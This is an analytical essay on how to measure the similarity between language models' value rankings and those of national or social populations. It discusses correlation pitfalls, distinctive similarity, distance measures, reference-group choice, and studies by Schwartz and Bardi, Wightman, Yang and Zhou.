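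Schwartz and Bardi correlated each national profile with the average of the other nations in its set. The median correlation was 0.92 for the representative samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. The main exceptions were black African samples, which rated conformity highest and self-direction unusually low. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. The lowest correlation was 0.57, for Ugandan students. The choice of questionnaire items doesn't seem to explain the agreement. When they split the items for each value at random into two sets, the resulting profiles correlated at 0.82 on average.

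Schwartz and Bardi's tentative explanation is that societies promote the values they need to function. Families and other close groups depend on cooperation, which favours benevolence. Groups also need people who work and solve problems willingly, which favours self-direction. Some room for personal pleasure keeps people from withdrawing their effort, whereas the pursuit of power often harms others. To explain the African exceptions, they point to large, multigenerational households, where living together requires more conformity. They did not test these explanations directly.

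If a model ranks benevolence first and power last, its value ranking will correlate highly with that of almost any nation. A developer could report a correlation of about 0.9 with Sweden, but the correlation with Japan or Brazil would probably be about as high.

A sample can correlate strongly with an international average and still differ considerably from it and from other samples. The samples of teachers in Singapore and students in the United States each correlated at 0.89 with the international average for their occupation. Compared with those averages, the Singaporean teachers gave more importance to tradition, security and conformity, and less to hedonism and self-direction. The American students gave more importance to hedonism and achievement, and much less to universalism. From the published ratings, I calculate a correlation of 0.47 between the two groups.

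### Overall and distinctive similarity

Personality psychologists have the same problem when they compare two people, because most people resemble the average person to some extent. Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, addresses it by distinguishing between similarity, normativeness and distinctiveness. Normativeness is how closely a profile resembles the average profile, and distinctiveness is how far each score lies above or below the average, as *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* explains. If w is the average profile, we can write two profiles as

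x = w + a and y = w + b.

Overall similarity is the correlation between x and y, whereas distinctive similarity is the correlation between a and b, which are what is left of x and y after we subtract the average. For the Singaporean teachers and American students, the distinctive correlation is −0.16 if we subtract each group's occupational average.

Suppose that the world average for five values equals the profile of population P, and that two countries differ from it only on self-direction and security:

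| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Achievement | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World average | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Country X | 5.0 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Country Y | 5.0 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

A model that gives exactly the world average correlates at 0.89 with X and 0.91 with Y. Its developer could present it as close to either country, although X and Y are on opposite sides of the conflict between security and independence. Subtracting the average from the model's profile leaves only zeros, so the model has no distinctive similarity to either country and the distinctive correlation is undefined.

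X and Y themselves correlate at 0.63, though their deviations from the average are exact opposites and their distinctive correlation is −1. To see why, subtract 4.0, the mean of every profile in the table, from all the scores. The sum of products that determines the correlation is then

Σxᵢyᵢ = Σwᵢ² + Σwᵢaᵢ + Σwᵢbᵢ + Σaᵢbᵢ.

The first term is 3.14, the two middle terms cancel, and the last is −0.72. The total is 2.42, so the shared average outweighs complete disagreement about everything else.

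Euclidean distance doesn't have this problem, because subtracting the same average from both profiles leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The model is 0.85 from each country, and the countries are 1.70 from each other. However, the distance doesn't show whether a model deviates from the average in the same direction as a country.

Like other correlations, distinctive correlations ignore the size of the differences, so a model that deviated from the average only by noise could still score highly. Researchers should therefore also report how far the model is from the average.

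The result also depends on which average the researcher subtracts. In research on couples, *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being* subtracted separate averages for men and women. A model that looks distinctively similar to Sweden after subtracting a world average could look different from Sweden after subtracting a European one. *Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads* leaves the average in the profiles and adds their positivity as a separate predictor. That method needs an outcome to predict, which a simple comparison between a model and a country doesn't have.

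Whether we should subtract the average depends on the claim we are testing. Agreement with the shared order is relevant evidence that a model's values are recognisably human, so we should keep the average when testing that claim, and a model that put power first would fail. To test whether a model suits Danes in particular, we should subtract the average, because a model suited to Brazilians would have the shared order too.

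Comparing a model's closeness to two populations also reduces the influence of what those populations share. Rystrøm and colleagues tested six models, and in Dutch, five were closer to Americans than to the Dutch. In Danish, three were closer to Americans, and in Portuguese, none were. These comparisons are a better test of whether models lean towards American values than a single correlation with the Netherlands would be.

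### Countries and other groups

Most studies choose a country as the reference population, partly because surveys publish their results by country. Wightman and colleagues tested how much this choice captures, using a survey of 29 European countries and Israel. They calculated how close each respondent was to each model, then tried to predict that closeness from the respondent's country and from 15 social traits, including education, income, religion and age.

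Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in closeness, depending on the model. The 15 social traits together explained about as much or less. Using both explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, so neither can replace the other. Reweighting the samples to give all countries a similar mix of people hardly changed the spread between countries, so the differences between countries were not due to their social make-up. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the standard deviation across countries fell only from 0.032 to 0.029.

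On average, the models were closest to Swedes and furthest from Bulgarians, with a gap of 0.09. The gap between Protestants and Muslims was about 0.05, and the gap between people who found it easiest and hardest to live on their household income was about 0.04. Men and women differed by only 0.01. More educated and wealthier respondents were generally closer to the models. Wightman and colleagues are concerned that widely used models could therefore reinforce the values of people who are already privileged.

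How much country mattered also depended on the questions. For six of the ten models, country explained much less on the 21 items of Schwartz's questionnaire than on the full set, both absolutely and relative to the social traits. The full set also covers topics such as climate policy, trust in institutions and the rights of gay people, where national politics probably matters more. Researchers studying basic values may therefore learn more from comparing religious or educational groups, but those studying political opinions should probably keep the countries separate.

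Some of the variation between countries may come from measurement. Davidov and colleagues found that average scores on these 21 items could not be safely compared across 20 European countries. If Bulgarians and Swedes use the response scale differently, their distances from a model's fixed answers will differ even if their values are the same.

Pooling people from different countries also requires choosing how to weight them. Wightman and colleagues did not weight countries by population, because large countries would dominate the results. But their sample has 842 respondents from Iceland and 2,420 from Germany, so each Icelander counts roughly 75 times as much as each German. It makes sense to weight people equally for a claim about Europeans in general and countries equally for a claim about European nations.

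### Who comes first and how close they are

The ranking of groups by how closely they resemble a model can be more stable than the scores themselves. When Wightman and colleagues resampled the models' answers, the 95% interval for one DeepSeek model widened from about 0.001 to 0.056, but the differences between social groups stayed much the same.

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, reports a similar pattern for seven open reward models. A reward model scores each answer option, and Yang converted the scores into an answer distribution with the same formula that language models use to turn raw scores into probabilities. On one set of questions, the reward models' similarity to all respondents combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. The ranking of 60 American demographic groups by similarity varied less, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between reward models. The reward models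 were closest to people from the South with less formal education, whereas the language models in the European study were closer to more educated people.

The conversion could explain part of this. Multiplying all of a reward model's numbers by three concentrates its answers on the top option, just as lowering a language model's temperature does. The absolute similarity therefore depends on the size of the rewards as well as on which answers they favour. Models with small rewards spread their answers almost evenly, which would also bring them closest to the most divided groups. Measuring how close each group is to a perfectly even distribution would show whether Yang's order reflects the opinions that reward models favour or only how divided each group is.

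Even a reliable ranking doesn't show that a model represents any group well. The closest of 60 groups may still be far from the model, so a study needs to report both the ranking and the distances.

### The average that nobody holds

A national average can be far from every person in the country. Suppose people's scores on ten values vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical person is then about √10, or 3.2, from the national average, and fewer than one person in 5,000 is within a distance of 1. A model that matched the average exactly would closely resemble almost nobody. It would still be closer to a typical person than a randomly chosen fellow citizen would be, since two citizens are typically about √20, or 4.5, apart. In the VALACT-15K study, the average model matched the average person almost perfectly, although individuals differed widely.

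Researchers can instead measure the distance to each person and average the results, as Wightman and colleagues did with their scores. With squared Euclidean distance, the two approaches are closely related. If m is the model's profile, X is a randomly chosen person's profile and μ is the population's average, then

E‖m − X‖² = ‖m − μ‖² + V,

where V is the total variance between people. Since V is the same for every model, both approaches put models in the same order. With ordinary gaps, the order can change. Suppose that 60% of people rate security at 2 and 40% rate it at 6, so that the average is 3.6:

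| Model's rating | Distance to the average | Average gap to a person | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0 | 1.92 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.60 | 4 |

The model with a rating of 3.6 matches the average rating. The model with a rating of 2 has a smaller average gap from individual people because it agrees completely with the majority, but it is much further from the minority. Which model is closer to the population depends on whether we care most about the average opinion, the typical disagreement or the people who disagree most. A researcher can report all three, or the share of people within a given distance of the model.

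### Closeness and human rights

A model can be close to a population and still give answers many people would consider wrong. In the World Values Survey, 91% of New Zealanders said it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. A model that matched Tajikistan's answers would call such violence at least partly justifiable most of the time.

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) studied this tension in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, BLOOM and Qwen. It measured how much more closely each model's survey answers resembled those of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries than those of other countries. Three language models then judged whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters. Their judgements matched the researchers' final labels in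 91% of a sample of 150 answers.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, such as BLOOM and Qwen, tended to violate human rights more often, but most of the differences between the models' rates could be due to chance. Under the Universal Declaration, BLOOM had the highest rate, at 15.6%, and GPT-4 the lowest, at 11.9%. GPT-3.5, which they describe as the most WEIRD model, had a rate of 13.9%, almost the same as Qwen's 14.0%. With a few hundred questions, the standard error of each rate is about 2 percentage points.

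The regional charters weaken the conclusion further. Under the declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, GPT-3.5 had the highest rate, at 16.7%, compared with 14.2% for BLOOM and 13.7% for Qwen. GPT-4 had the lowest rate under every charter, which may reflect its greater ability or different training rather than its similarity to Western countries.

Some of the supposed violations were factual claims rather than endorsements. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are prevented from running "fairly often" in the country's elections, and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights. Someone who strongly supports free elections could give the same answer. Other answers are clearer violations, such as agreeing that a man who can't father children is not a real man.

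The study therefore gives little evidence that making models less Western makes them worse. Still, distance from a population and conflict with a moral standard are different quantities. Zhou and colleagues suggest training models on explicit principles, including human rights, while also using feedback from the public. This would add a standard that doesn't depend on how many people in a country agree with it, but someone would still have to choose the principles and decide how to apply them.

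### Reasons to match and reasons not to

Developers have reasons to match a model to a population even when the model is not simulating a survey. Rystrøm and colleagues define cultural alignment as reproducing a population's distribution of opinions, and they worry that models made mostly by American companies will represent other cultures badly. A second, democratic argument is that if a model influences millions of people, its developers need some justification for the values it promotes, and those people's values are a more defensible starting point than the developers' own.

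Matching what people say in a survey also means matching their mistakes and hasty answers. A developer could aim instead for considered values, the values people would hold after learning more and discussing the question with others. To measure these, researchers could give a sample of people information and time for discussion, then ask the questions again. The answers would depend on which information the organisers chose and might be far from what most of the public currently thinks. People could then reasonably object that the model represents an improved version of them that they never agreed to.

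Comparing a model with values that most societies share avoids some of this difficulty. The order of values that Schwartz and Bardi found suggests that a model which gives benevolence high priority and power low priority would be acceptable in many countries. But this doesn't help where countries X and Y disagree, which is where the choice of population matters most. An order also isn't right just because most societies share it. According to Schwartz and Bardi, benevolence ranks above universalism because groups depend on loyalty among their members. This may explain why people put those close to them before strangers, but it doesn't show that a model used by strangers all over the world should do the same.

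For some values, a good model should probably differ from any population. Most people want some power, and this is usually harmless in an individual. Population P rates power at 2.7, and an AI system that acted on that priority while working for millions of users could do far more damage than one person with the same score. A model that rated power at 1 would be further from P, but I would consider it safer. An assistant can also help people act on their own values without sharing them, as a good lawyer or librarian does. In that role, understanding and respecting a user's values matters more than having a similar profile.
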